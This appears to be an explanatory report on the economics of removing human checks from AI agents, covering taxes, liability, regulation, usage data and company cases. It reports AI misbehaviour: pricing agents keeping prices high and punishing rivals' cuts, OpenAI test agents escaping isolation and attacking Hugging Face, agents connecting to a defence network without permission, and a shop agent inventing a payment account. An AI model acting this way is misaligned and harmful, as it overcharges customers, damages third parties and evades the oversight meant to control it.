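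extra margin × sales > payroll saved by automating

Suppose a firm with a team keeps 90 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for the model but before payroll, while an automated firm keeps 70 cents but spends $300,000 less on payroll. Keeping the team is then more profitable only if sales exceed $1.5 million. Local spending might support sales of $1.8 million per firm if every firm in the area keeps its team, but only $1.3 million if every firm automates. Either situation can last because no firm gains by switching alone. If payroll is $500,000 with a team and $200,000 without one, each firm makes $1.12 million when all keep their teams and $710,000 when all automate. A firm that rebuilt its team while the others stayed automated would make only $670,000.

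Banerjee and Wang's remedy is also different. Automated firms would pay those that keep their teams, and the payments could stop once teams have returned, because the better outcome then sustains itself. Discouraging a firm that always gains by automating would take a permanent tax. Their result depends on AI fees leaving the local area, which is realistic for a town of law offices but less so for a country that is home to the AI companies.

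Replacing workers quickly can harm others even if everybody eventually finds work. *Too fast to adjust* (2026) models displaced workers as sharing a limited number of retraining places, so one firm's layoffs lengthen the queue for workers from other firms, and more of them give up. At the paper's benchmark retraining capacity, shortening the adoption period by about 70% makes people better off only if productivity ends up at least 7.2% higher as a result, and market output breaks even only if productivity ends up 12.0% higher. A company deciding how quickly to remove people pays for its own severance and training, but not for the harm that the longer queue does to other firms' workers.

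### How taxes favour software over wages

Taxes on labour can make a company choose software even when a person would use fewer resources. Suppose somebody would check an agent's work for $20 in take-home pay, and software could do it for $24. Without taxes, the company would hire the person. If tax takes 30% of what an employer pays for labour, the company must pay $28.57 for the person to take home $20. It then saves $4.57 by buying the software, although the job uses $24 of resources instead of $20 of somebody's time. This assumes that the employer bears the tax. If the person accepts lower take-home pay, the distortion is smaller.

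*Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimates effective US tax rates, which account for allowances and deductions as well as the official rates.

| What the tax falls on | Effective rate |
|---|---|
| Labour | 25.5% to 33.5% |
| Software and equipment, 2000 | about 20% |
| Software and equipment, 2010s | 10% |
| Software and equipment, after the 2017 tax reform | 5% |

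About half of the fall came from more generous rules on depreciation, which let companies deduct the cost of equipment sooner. Suppose a company buys a server for $100,000 and pays corporate tax at 21%. If it deducts the whole cost at once, it saves $21,000 in tax. If it deducts a fifth now and a fifth in each of the next four years, it still saves $21,000 in total, but at an interest rate of 8% those savings are worth only about $18,100 today. Deducting the whole cost at once is therefore like a discount of nearly 3% on the server.

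The 2017 rules began to expire in 2023, and by 2024 companies could immediately deduct only 60% of the cost of most equipment. In July 2025, Congress restored the full immediate deduction for equipment bought after 19 January 2025 and made it permanent. The 5% estimate therefore fits the 2026 rules better than it fit the 2024 rules.

Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that the best tax rates would be about 18% on labour and 27% on capital, whereas labour is currently taxed more than capital. Moving to those rates would reduce the range of automated tasks by 4.1% and raise employment by 4.02%. If those rates could not be adopted, an extra tax could stop firms from automating a task unless doing so cut costs by more than 10.15%, which would raise employment by 1.14%. They focus on automation that barely saves money, because it displaces workers for almost no gain in output.

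Critics dispute both the rates and the remedy. The Tax Foundation objects that the argument overlooks what workers can produce elsewhere once self-checkout machines replace them at the tills. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2020), a think tank, said that a related report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compared taxes on labour and machinery wrongly, and warned that a higher tax on machinery would slow wage growth. The best rates depend heavily on how much people would work and save under different taxes, which economists can estimate only roughly.

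These rates probably overstate the effect on AI agents. A company that rents an agent by usage deducts the bill in the same year, just as it deducts wages. The immediate write-off goes to whoever owns the data centre, and the customer gains only if competition forces the owner to pass on the saving. The tax on labour still favours agents. US employers pay 7.65% on most wages towards Social Security and Medicare, which adds about 8 cents to the $1 invoice approval in the running example. That could change a close decision, but it wouldn't matter to a company that saves $6 from the approval.

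### High prices without an agreement

A company can also profit from an agent that makes nothing cheaper or better. If the agent learns to keep prices high, the extra profit comes from customers.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two competing firms whose prices were set by simple learning programs. In each round, a program sees the last prices, chooses its own and receives a profit. It keeps a table of estimates, Q, of what each price is worth in each situation, and updates the entry it has just used:

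new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × best Q in the next situation)

α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives future profit. At first it often tries random prices, and later it mostly picks the price with the highest Q. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they couldn't communicate except through their prices.

The researchers measured how far profits rose from the competitive level towards what the two firms would earn as a monopoly. In the main experiment, the programs got about 85% of the way, which is about 44% more profit than under competition, given the costs and demand the researchers used. With three firms, the programs got 64% of the way, and with four, 56%.

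The programs had also learned to punish price cuts. When the researchers forced one to cut its price, the other cut its own in the next round, and both then returned to high prices over several rounds. The retaliation made undercutting unprofitable, which is how human cartels deter their members from doing it.

Learning took about 850,000 rounds on average. At one price change every five minutes, that would be eight years, during which costs and competitors would change. A company could train its program in a simulator, but its rival's program might not behave like the simulated one. Later studies suggest that punishment is only part of the explanation for the high prices. According to *An Economy of AI Agents*, programs may settle on high prices because they stop experimenting before they discover that a lower price would be more profitable. Customers pay too much under either explanation,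 but making the programs explore more pushes prices back towards the competitive level.

#### German petrol stations

The best evidence from a real market comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024). Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, but the stations didn't announce when they adopted it, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in each station's behaviour, such as how often it changed prices and how quickly it responded to rivals. Because stations that adopt software may differ from others in other ways, the researchers also used adoption by the rest of a station's brand to predict whether that station would adopt.

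Stations with no local competitor didn't raise their margins after adopting the software. In the study's 2020 working version, margins rose by about 9% on average at adopting stations that had competitors. In areas with two stations, margins rose by 28% if both adopted and didn't change if only one did. The published version has different estimates but the same pattern. If the software mainly cut costs or predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too. Margins also took about a year to rise, as they would if the programs were learning about each other.

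A station that sells 3 million litres a year at a margin of 8 cents a litre earns €240,000 before its other costs. A 28% rise in that margin would add €67,200, all paid by drivers. The researchers had to infer who used the software and couldn't see inside it, so they can't prove that it learned to punish price cuts as the simulated programs did.

#### Language models setting prices

Language models need far less practice to arrive at high prices. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 agents set prices in a market like Calvano and colleagues'. Within 300 rounds, the agents charged more than the competitive price, without any instruction to collude. Their written plans often mentioned avoiding a price war. Adding a reminder that lower prices usually bring more sales lowered the agents' prices, but not to the competitive level.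 A company could therefore raise its prices unintentionally by changing a sentence in its agents' instructions.

Having a manager review prices wouldn't necessarily protect customers, because the manager has no reason to reject a profitable price. Competition law also offers limited help, since a violation in the United States or the European Union generally requires some form of agreement or coordination between firms.

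Customers can do some checking themselves. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulated an online platform and its sellers separately learning to exploit the weaknesses of AI shopping agents, such as favouring products near the top of a list. The combined harm was 37.1% when customers always followed the agent's recommendation. It fell to 33.7% when they ignored the recommendation and picked the best product themselves in 10% of purchases, and to 15.1% when they did so in half. But customers who chose for themselves half the time would lose much of the agent's convenience.

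### Who pays when an agent errs

The rule for deciding whether to keep a check counts only the company's own losses. In the earlier example, each error cost $500, and a $4 check prevented an average loss of $6 a case. If the company bears only $100 of each error and other people bear the remaining $400, the check saves the company $1.20 a case, which is less than its $4 cost, so the company will drop it. The check becomes worth keeping again if the injured people recover at least about 58% of their losses from the company on average. Few people will sue over $400, so the company may never face that much liability. Catalini and colleagues propose liability rules that make companies pay for such harm, because otherwise careful companies could lose out to reckless ones.

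Who pays first depends on whom the mistake hurts.

| Mistake | Who usually pays first | What could shift the cost |
|---|---|---|
| An agent pays a supplier twice | The company using the agent | The supplier returns the money |
| A chatbot gives a customer false information | The customer | A claim against the company |
| An agent damages a stranger's computer | The stranger | Proof of whose agent did it |
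| Faulty AI software injures a consumer in the EU | The consumer | A claim against the manufacturer |

The company can seldom pass much of its loss on to the AI provider, whose standard contract often limits damages to roughly what the customer paid over the past year. If an agent costs 20 cents an invoice and handles 100,000 invoices a year, the limit would be $20,000, enough to cover 40 wrong payments of $500.

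In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the best-known case about a chatbot, a Canadian small-claims tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages of C$650.88, plus interest and fees. Jake Moffatt had asked Air Canada's chatbot in 2022 about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It told him he could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and Air Canada refused him a refund. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this.

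If a chatbot saves C$5 per conversation compared with a human agent, one such award cancels the savings from about 130 conversations. But most customers with a similar complaint would never bring a claim, and the ruling doesn't bind other courts. It matters more as a sign that companies can't easily blame the software. A California law in force since January 2026 explicitly bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the system caused the harm autonomously, though the claimant still has to prove the rest of the case.

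New EU product liability rules treat software, including AI, as a product. For products sold from 9 December 2026, consumers won't have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent, but they will still have to show that the product was defective and caused the damage. Courts can presume parts of this when the technology makes proof too difficult. The rules cover injury, damage to private property and lost personal data, so they won't help a business whose agent overpaid a supplier.

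#### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI, a developer of AI agents rather than a customer using them. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports the state's claim that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

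No court has ruled on the claim. But the suit avoids the weakness of liability for small losses, which is that it depends on thousands of individuals finding it worthwhile to sue. If California wins, developers will have a stronger reason to monitor agents while testing them. The effect on a company that only uses an agent is less certain, because the case is about the developer's safeguards.

#### Finding the responsible person

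When several agents work together, someone they harm may not know whom to sue. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine somebody who lets an AI agent speed up their home internet. The agent makes copies of itself and consults other companies' agents, and together they connect to a defence contractor's network without permission. By the time investigators arrive, some of the agents no longer exist, and no company recognises the agent that approved the connection.

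Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, owned by people and run by AI systems. Each action would need a digital certificate, so that a victim could trace the action to an owner and claim against the company's assets. But if an agent did $5 million of damage on behalf of a company worth $200,000, the victims would bear most of the loss unless the company had insurance or the law required the owners to pay.

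### Insurers and AI exclusions

Insurance could spread such losses, but some insurers have begun to exclude them. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drew up a broader exclusion for several types of professional cover. Other insurers have begun to offer cover for AI losses. Armilla, for example, began selling cover through the Lloyd's market in 2025 for losses when AI tools perform worse than expected.

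An exclusion doesn't always make a company more careful. Suppose an agent has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of doing $5 million of damage. A large company without insurance faces an average loss of $5,000 a year and would pay up to that much for a check that removed the risk. A company worth $200,000 can lose only that amount, so its average loss is $200 a year and it would pay no more than $200 for the same check. If it had to insure against the full $5 million, an insurer would charge more than $5,000 a year but might charge less if a person approved risky actions. Compulsory insurance would therefore give small companies more reason than an exclusion to keep a check in place, provided insurers can tell a real check from a meaningless one.

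### Legal duties to keep a person involved

The EU's AI Act regulates human oversight directly. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. In proportion to the risk, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it isn't working properly;
- guard against relying on it too much;
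- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it safely.

Another article requires the organisation using the system to give this job to people with the necessary training and authority. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to approve every action, with one exception. When a system identifies people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

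High-risk systems include many that screen job applicants or assess people for loans. An agent that only pays supplier invoices would normally fall outside the rules. The duty was originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses. Amendments that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 move that date to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys. Companies should confirm both new dates in the consolidated text before planning around them.

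Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. Companies can automate such decisions for a contract or with the person's consent, but the person can still ask for a human to intervene. A lender that drops its loan officers therefore has to keep someone who can reconsider refusals.

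A legal duty to check an AI agent's work can make companies pay for checks that do little good. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, in which people judged criminal cases before trial, some of them with a computer's risk score. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities. A company could meet a duty of oversight with a trained reviewer who rarely disagrees with the system. A regulator would have to measure how many errors such reviewers catch to know whether the spending was worthwhile.

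### Tools and agents across a whole economy

Governments also have reasons to want autonomous agents. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, published by the research organisation RAND, compares two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In one, AI only helps people to work and do research. In the other, agents can do any job as well as people or better, and can eventually replicate themselves. Output in the two economies is

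Tools only: Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1−α)

Agents: Y = K^α × (A × (L + ωM))^(1−α)

K is physical capital, A is the level of technology, L is the number of human workers and M is the number of agents. Each agent does the work of ω people, and α is capital's share of output, which Sytsma sets at 0.35. Agents also do research, which makes A grow faster. M depends on how much computing power the economy buys and how many agents each unit of that power can run.

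Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The economy with agents grew faster by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median of 2.6.

| | Tools only | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth per year | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median growth per year | 2.0% | 4.6% |

By 2045, the economy with agents was about 3.6 times as large on average, but a few extreme runs account for much of that. At the median growth rates, it would be only about 65% larger after 20 years, and at the average rates about twice as large.

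Part of the gap follows directly from the two equations. The number of workers in the tools-only economy can grow only as fast as the population, at 0.5% to 0.7% a year, whereas the other economy can buy more workers. Sytsma calls the faster growth unsurprising for this reason. The values of ω range from 1 to 10, so no run includes agents that do less than an average worker. The number of agents that a unit of computing power can run varies a thousandfold. This number affected the gap more than any other, and Sytsma describes its range as highly speculative.

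The model also assumes that developers have made agents safe and that people can change jobs without disruption. It therefore leaves out the layoffs, mistakes and lawsuits that could reduce the gain. In about 2% of runs, the economy with agents grew more slowly, by around 0.1 percentage points a year. This happened when agents were relatively inefficient and computing power was scarce.

Sytsma also estimates that safety would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's GDP to justify choosing tools only, depending on how much a society dislikes risk and counting gains up to 2045. Someone who thinks autonomous agents carry even a small risk of an enormous catastrophe could easily value safety at more than that. But a government that expects the risk to be manageable would see a strong reason to hurry, because developing agents that can replicate themselves a year sooner is worth about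 60% of a year's GDP in the median run.

These figures are of little use in deciding whether a particular company should drop a check. In the tools-only economy, agents can't work independently at all, while a company that keeps one approval can still let agents do everything else. In the runs where agents made up less than a quarter of researchers, growth was only slightly faster than with tools alone, and the largest gains came when they made up more than 90%. If that is right, most of the national gain would depend on replacing people throughout research, which no company can bring about by removing its own approvers.

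## Comparing the predicted gains with what organisations did

If reducing human intervention is as profitable as its advocates expect, organisations should be doing it quickly, and their costs should fall without a matching fall in quality. Usage records, surveys and company accounts can partly test these predictions. The usage records come mostly from companies that sell AI, and the best-known claims of savings come from chief executives with something to promote.

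### How long agents work alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the most detailed figures. It covers millions of interactions with the company's models, including sessions of Claude Code, its programming agent. A turn begins when Claude Code starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the threshold for the longest 0.1% rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that new users and a return from holiday projects to ordinary work may explain the fall.

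Claude Code users also supervise it differently as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of them, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. They stepped in when something needed correcting instead of approving each action.

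Users step in far less often when they interrupt an agent only as needed than when they approve every action. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a typical session has about four turns, and each prompt sets off about ten actions. A user who approved every action would therefore make about 40 decisions a session, while one who interrupts 9% of turns steps in about once every three sessions.

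Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff also fell, from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. If an intervention takes five minutes of a $60-an-hour employee's time, the drop saves about $10.50 a session. Some of the improvement may have come from staff learning to give better instructions rather than from the model.

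Outside Claude Code, Anthropic looked at nearly a million actions by its customers' agents. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones, where checking each step takes more work.

The 73% is probably too high, because Claude did the classifying and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. However, the figure also leaves out any review that happens later in a customer's own systems, which Anthropic can't see. The sample gives extra weight to jobs with many steps, and software engineering accounts for nearly half of it, so it is weak evidence of how many companies have removed people from, say, their accounts departments.

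### The deployment overhang

Anthropic concludes that there is a deployment overhang, meaning that models could handle more autonomy than their users give them. One piece of evidence is that the longest turns in Claude Code grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, so users were probably giving existing models more freedom. Another is METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while the longest turns lasted only about 42 minutes.

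Anthropic acknowledges that the last two figures aren't directly comparable, because five hours is the time a person would need and 42 minutes is the time the agent ran. If the agent works ten times as fast as a person, it would finish a five-hour task in 30 minutes, so the gap would disappear.

A 50% success rate is also too low for many jobs. A company would be foolish to have an agent pay its suppliers if the agent succeeded only half the time. The overhang is lost profit only where a human check costs more than the errors it prevents, and Anthropic's data don't show how often that is true.

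#### Replacing approvals with software

Anthropic's later data suggest that many approvals in Claude Code had become nearly worthless. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for permission, though they rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them. A quarter of interactive sessions already began with permission checks bypassed. In August 2026 the company made auto mode, in which a separate AI classifier reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, the default for individuals and small teams. In October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

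Before the change, 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task in which one permission request was replaced with a plainly dangerous command. The testers blocked the command 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers blocked six that the classifier had let through.

We can use those numbers to estimate how much a human approval saves when the classifier already checks each command. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and would cost $10,000 if it ran. A person alone would prevent an average loss of $1.36 per command, and the classifier alone would prevent $8.90. Adding the person to the classifier would prevent only another 6 cents, while five seconds of a $60-an-hour developer's time costs 8 cents.

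The testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have cared less than a developer who could lose a real database. Anthropic also sells the product and earns more when agents run for longer. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

People still make most of the decisions about what to do. In about 400,000 interactive sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic found that users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the decisions about how to carry them out. A prompt from an expert in the subject set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate knowledge. A company that replaced its experts with lower-paid, less knowledgeable staff to instruct the same agent might therefore lose more than it saved in wages.

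These figures exclude sessions that run without a user present, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of activity. Claude Code's work as a whole must therefore involve less human planning, on average, than these figures show.

### What companies allow in live systems

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed the builders of 86 systems that real users were using or trying out, and interviewed 20 teams. Of the systems, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran for fewer than five. Three quarters depended mainly on people to judge the results. Teams gave up some capability to keep their agents reliable, and often released them to their own employees first because mistakes would do less harm there.

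These teams still thought their agents were worthwhile. Of those who had compared an agent with other software or with people, 83% preferred the agent. Teams interviewed said that agents taking minutes could still be ten times faster than people, and that running costs were negligible compared with the wages of doctors or senior engineers. Most of the systems worked in the background, and two thirds of respondents could accept waiting minutes or longer for an answer. So a company can get much of the benefit while a person still checks the output, which weakens the case for removing that check.

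The respondents had built the agents themselves, and many came from the researchers' professional networks. Pan and colleagues collected the data between April and November 2025 and warn against treating the data as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Agents have improved a lot since then.

#### The fall from 75% to 56%

More recent surveys don't show companies steadily reducing human review. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports two surveys by the technology publication VentureBeat. In July 2026, 75% of respondents whose organisations used autonomous agents said their organisation either let some agents change live systems without human review or was building towards that within a year. In August, the share was 56%.

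The August sample contained more people with the final say over AI purchases, 53% compared with 44% in July. But those people were more favourable to unreviewed changes than everybody else, so the new mix should have pushed the total up. Their own figure fell from 88% to 61%. Working back from the totals, the figure for the others fell from about 65% to about 50%. If nobody in either group had changed their mind, the August total would have been about 77%. (This assumes that the mix was the same among organisations using agents as among all respondents.)

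That rules out one explanation, but the samples could differ in other ways because VentureBeat surveyed separate groups of volunteers. Only about 118 of the August respondents used autonomous agents, so chance alone could move that month's figure by about nine points either way. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future also rose, from 20% to 42%, which makes a real change more likely. Nobody has established the cause. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, but VentureBeat didn't ask respondents whether that had changed their plans.

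The headline also combines what companies do with what they intend. In August, 32% of organisations that had agents already allowed changes without review, but only for particular low-risk agents or changes. Another 24% were working towards allowing this. A company can drop a plan without changing how it works today, whereas a fall in actual use would mean that companies had tried working without reviewers and gone back.

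*Autonomous AI Forces a Key Enterprise Architecture Choice* (Blake, 2026) reports an even sharper change in a KPMG survey of technology companies, all of which were using agents. The share that had identified high-risk uses in which AI may not decide alone rose from 22% to 67% in one quarter. This needn't mean less autonomy overall, since a company may ban agents from approving loans while letting them answer more emails.

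Surveys with broader questions give higher figures for autonomy. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports that over half of 3,600 decision-makers said their AI could act on its own. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) reports that 41% let agents make or approve material business decisions. "Can act on its own" might describe an agent that pays suppliers or one that sorts the post, so we can't tell from these figures how much human work remains.

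### Customer service

Customer service should be a good place to remove people, since companies receive many similar requests and pay someone to handle each one. Three large companies made well-known attempts to do this.

| Company | Human work removed | Claimed gain | Quality | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klarna, payments | AI took over two thirds of service chats in its first month, early in 2024 | $40 million more profit expected in 2024 | Klarna reported equal satisfaction and 25% fewer repeat enquiries, but its chief executive later said quality had suffered | Began recruiting people again in 2025 and kept the AI |
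| Salesforce, business software | Support staff fell from about 9,000 to about 5,000 by September 2025 | About $100 million a year | Salesforce reported similar satisfaction | Moved some staff to other jobs |
| Commonwealth Bank of Australia | The bank planned to cut 45 jobs after introducing a voice bot in 2025 | 2,000 fewer calls a week | The staff union said calls were rising and people were working overtime | The bank apologised and withdrew the cuts within weeks |

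Klarna said its assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents, and it expected to gain about $57,000 for each. It made that forecast after a single month, while preparing to go public. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had lowered quality. Klarna wanted customers to be able to reach a person, but it did not go back to having people answer every chat. It seems to have cut too far and then corrected part of the mistake, but it did not find that the AI saved nothing.

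By Salesforce's figures, removing 4,000 jobs saved $100 million. That is only $25,000 a job, well below the full cost of employing a support worker in the United States. The company still pays some of these people, whom it moved to other roles, and it also has to pay to run the AI. Salesforce sells the same agents to other companies, so it has a strong reason to present its own experience as a success. In December 2025 The Information reported that Salesforce was relying more on fixed rules in this product because language models sometimes skipped instructions. Some of the saving may therefore come from ordinary automation.

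At Commonwealth Bank, the claimed fall of 2,000 calls a week could hardly have justified cutting 45 jobs. If a call takes six minutes, the fall would save 200 hours a week, about the work of five full-time employees. To free 45, each avoided call would have had to save about 54 minutes. The bank said its assessment had not adequately considered all the relevant business factors, and that the jobs were not redundant after all.

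None of these figures is an audited measure of what the AI saved. A company's accounts may show lower spending on customer service, but they don't show what the company would have spent without AI or how many customers left after a bad conversation.

### Software without human code review

Most companies that give programming agents more freedom still have people review the finished code. Adobe uses Claude Code's auto mode to build and check pricing pages for more than 90 countries, and Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses it for overnight research. Engineers at both companies then review the results. Anthropic says businesses using auto mode submit about 25% more code changes for review.

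If a developer costs $120 an hour and the extra changes are as useful as the rest, 25% more output is worth $30 an hour. But the businesses that chose auto mode may have been more productive anyway, and some of the extra changes may be trivial. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite some supporting evidence from a natural experiment, in which organisations using the coding agent in Cursor, a rival product, merged 26% more changes than those without it. Merged changes are a better measure than submitted ones because somebody has accepted them.

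StrongDM, a security-software company, also removed the final review. In February 2026 it described a small team whose rules barred people from writing or reviewing code. The team wrote scenarios that the software had to handle, kept them hidden from the agents, and tested the software against simulated copies of outside services such as Slack. In the terms used earlier, StrongDM moved human work from checking candidates to building the evaluator.

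StrongDM also suggested that a team spending less than $1,000 a day on AI for each engineer could automate more. Over an eight-hour day, $1,000 is $125 an hour, about as much as the engineer costs. Spending that much pays off only if each engineer then produces at least twice as much software of the same quality.

Companies can't assume that tests will catch what reviewers would have caught. In the August VentureBeat survey, 61% of organisations that test their AI before release said that, within the past year, at least one agent or feature had passed and then caused a failure that customers noticed. One such failure among thousands of releases might be acceptable, but the survey didn't count releases. It therefore shows that these failures are widespread among companies but doesn't give a failure rate.

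### Driverless taxis and their remote staff

Waymo, the taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has removed more human labour than any of the customer-service companies. In February 2026 it told a US senator that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. A car that can't interpret a blocked road may send a request for help, which an assistant answers without steering the car.

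With one driver in each car, the fleet would need 3,000 people on duty, about 43 times the number of assistants. If drivers and assistants both cost $25 an hour, using assistants instead of drivers cuts the labour cost per car from $25 an hour to about 58 cents. Waymo also pays for expensive vehicles, cleaning, charging, repairs and staff who recover stranded cars. The group of Alphabet businesses that includes Waymo had an operating loss of about $4.4 billion on revenue of $1.6 billion in 2024, according to Alphabet's audited accounts. Alphabet doesn't publish Waymo's share of that loss, and much of the spending is on growth, so the accounts can't show whether an established service would make money.

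Waymo's researchers reported that its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries over 56.7 million miles than human drivers would have had. The analysis is the company's own, but US rules require Waymo to report crashes, so outsiders can check much of the data.

Removing drivers can add workers elsewhere, as it did at Waymo's rival Cruise. The New York Times reported in 2023 that Cruise employed about 1.5 operations workers per car, and that staff had to assist a car every 2.5 to five miles. Cruise's figure covers more kinds of work than Waymo's figure of 70 assistants, but Cruise had still hardly reduced labour. California suspended Cruise's permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

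### Anthropic's shop

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent chose the stock, set prices, ordered goods and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. Over about a month, the shop's value fell from $1,000 to under $800. The agent sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and at one point told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.

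Anthropic had removed the shop's manager, but saving the manager's wages didn't help when the shop lost money on its sales. Anthropic's account is more credible than most because publishing a failure did not help the company sell its own products. However, the customers were Anthropic employees who enjoyed tricking the agent, which would happen less in an ordinary shop.

Anthropic reported a second phase in December 2025, with newer models, better tools and another agent acting as chief executive. The shop largely stopped losing money. Anthropic gave much of the credit to making the agent follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The chief-executive agent was less useful and approved far more requests for lenient treatment than it refused. So the shop improved partly because Anthropic gave the agent less freedom in how it worked, contrary to the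 idea that a system will do better when less of its method is specified.

Longer runs also cause problems in simulations. Wang and colleagues, who traced failed agent runs back to their first errors, cite a simulated vending business in which every model had some runs that went off course because it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in loops.

### AI companies' own research

AI companies should be among the first to gain from reducing human intervention, because they have the best models, skilled users and work that software can partly check. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that the share was 25% in October 2024 and that human developers review the code. Agents and developers together finished one complicated migration six times faster than a year earlier.

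Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) nevertheless finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at Google DeepMind. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's article on the report, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor measure of how much less work people do. A developer may spend an hour deciding what to change and another checking it, even if the agent writes every line.

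Suppose the 12% of changes made without people used to take 12% of all research time. Removing that time would make the research only 1.14 times as fast. Agents also save time on the other 88% of changes, but researchers still have to choose experiments and wait for computers to run them.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, seemed to take a different view a few weeks later. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, adds that Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, and that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that recursive self-improvement runs without people.

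Both statements could be true. A lab can release models more often without the models' abilities growing faster each year, and self-improvement can be important without yet changing the overall trend. A company also has reason to be careful about claiming rapid automation in a safety report, because rapid automation could call for stricter safeguards, while a newspaper interview is a chance to impress customers and investors. The report's figures are more useful because they measure something specific, although Google produced them itself.

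An outside examination doesn't necessarily solve this problem. METR had unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the material could help competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

Published research offers further evidence on whether a wider search produces more discoveries. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) found no appreciable acceleration yet in the public record of improvements to algorithms. It describes this as puzzling because researchers had reported in January that a simple model improved on the best-known results for all five optimisation problems they tried. The record ends before the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October and omits improvements that companies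 keep secret.

Physical work limits the gain in other sciences, because faster analysis doesn't make cells grow more quickly. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that scientists use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

### Productivity across the economy

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman looked for the gains in US national statistics. He estimates that building data centres has raised US output by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effects of the stock market boom. But such spending would raise output for a while even if nobody found the finished data centres useful. He calls the signs of productivity gains from using AI "debatable and not large".

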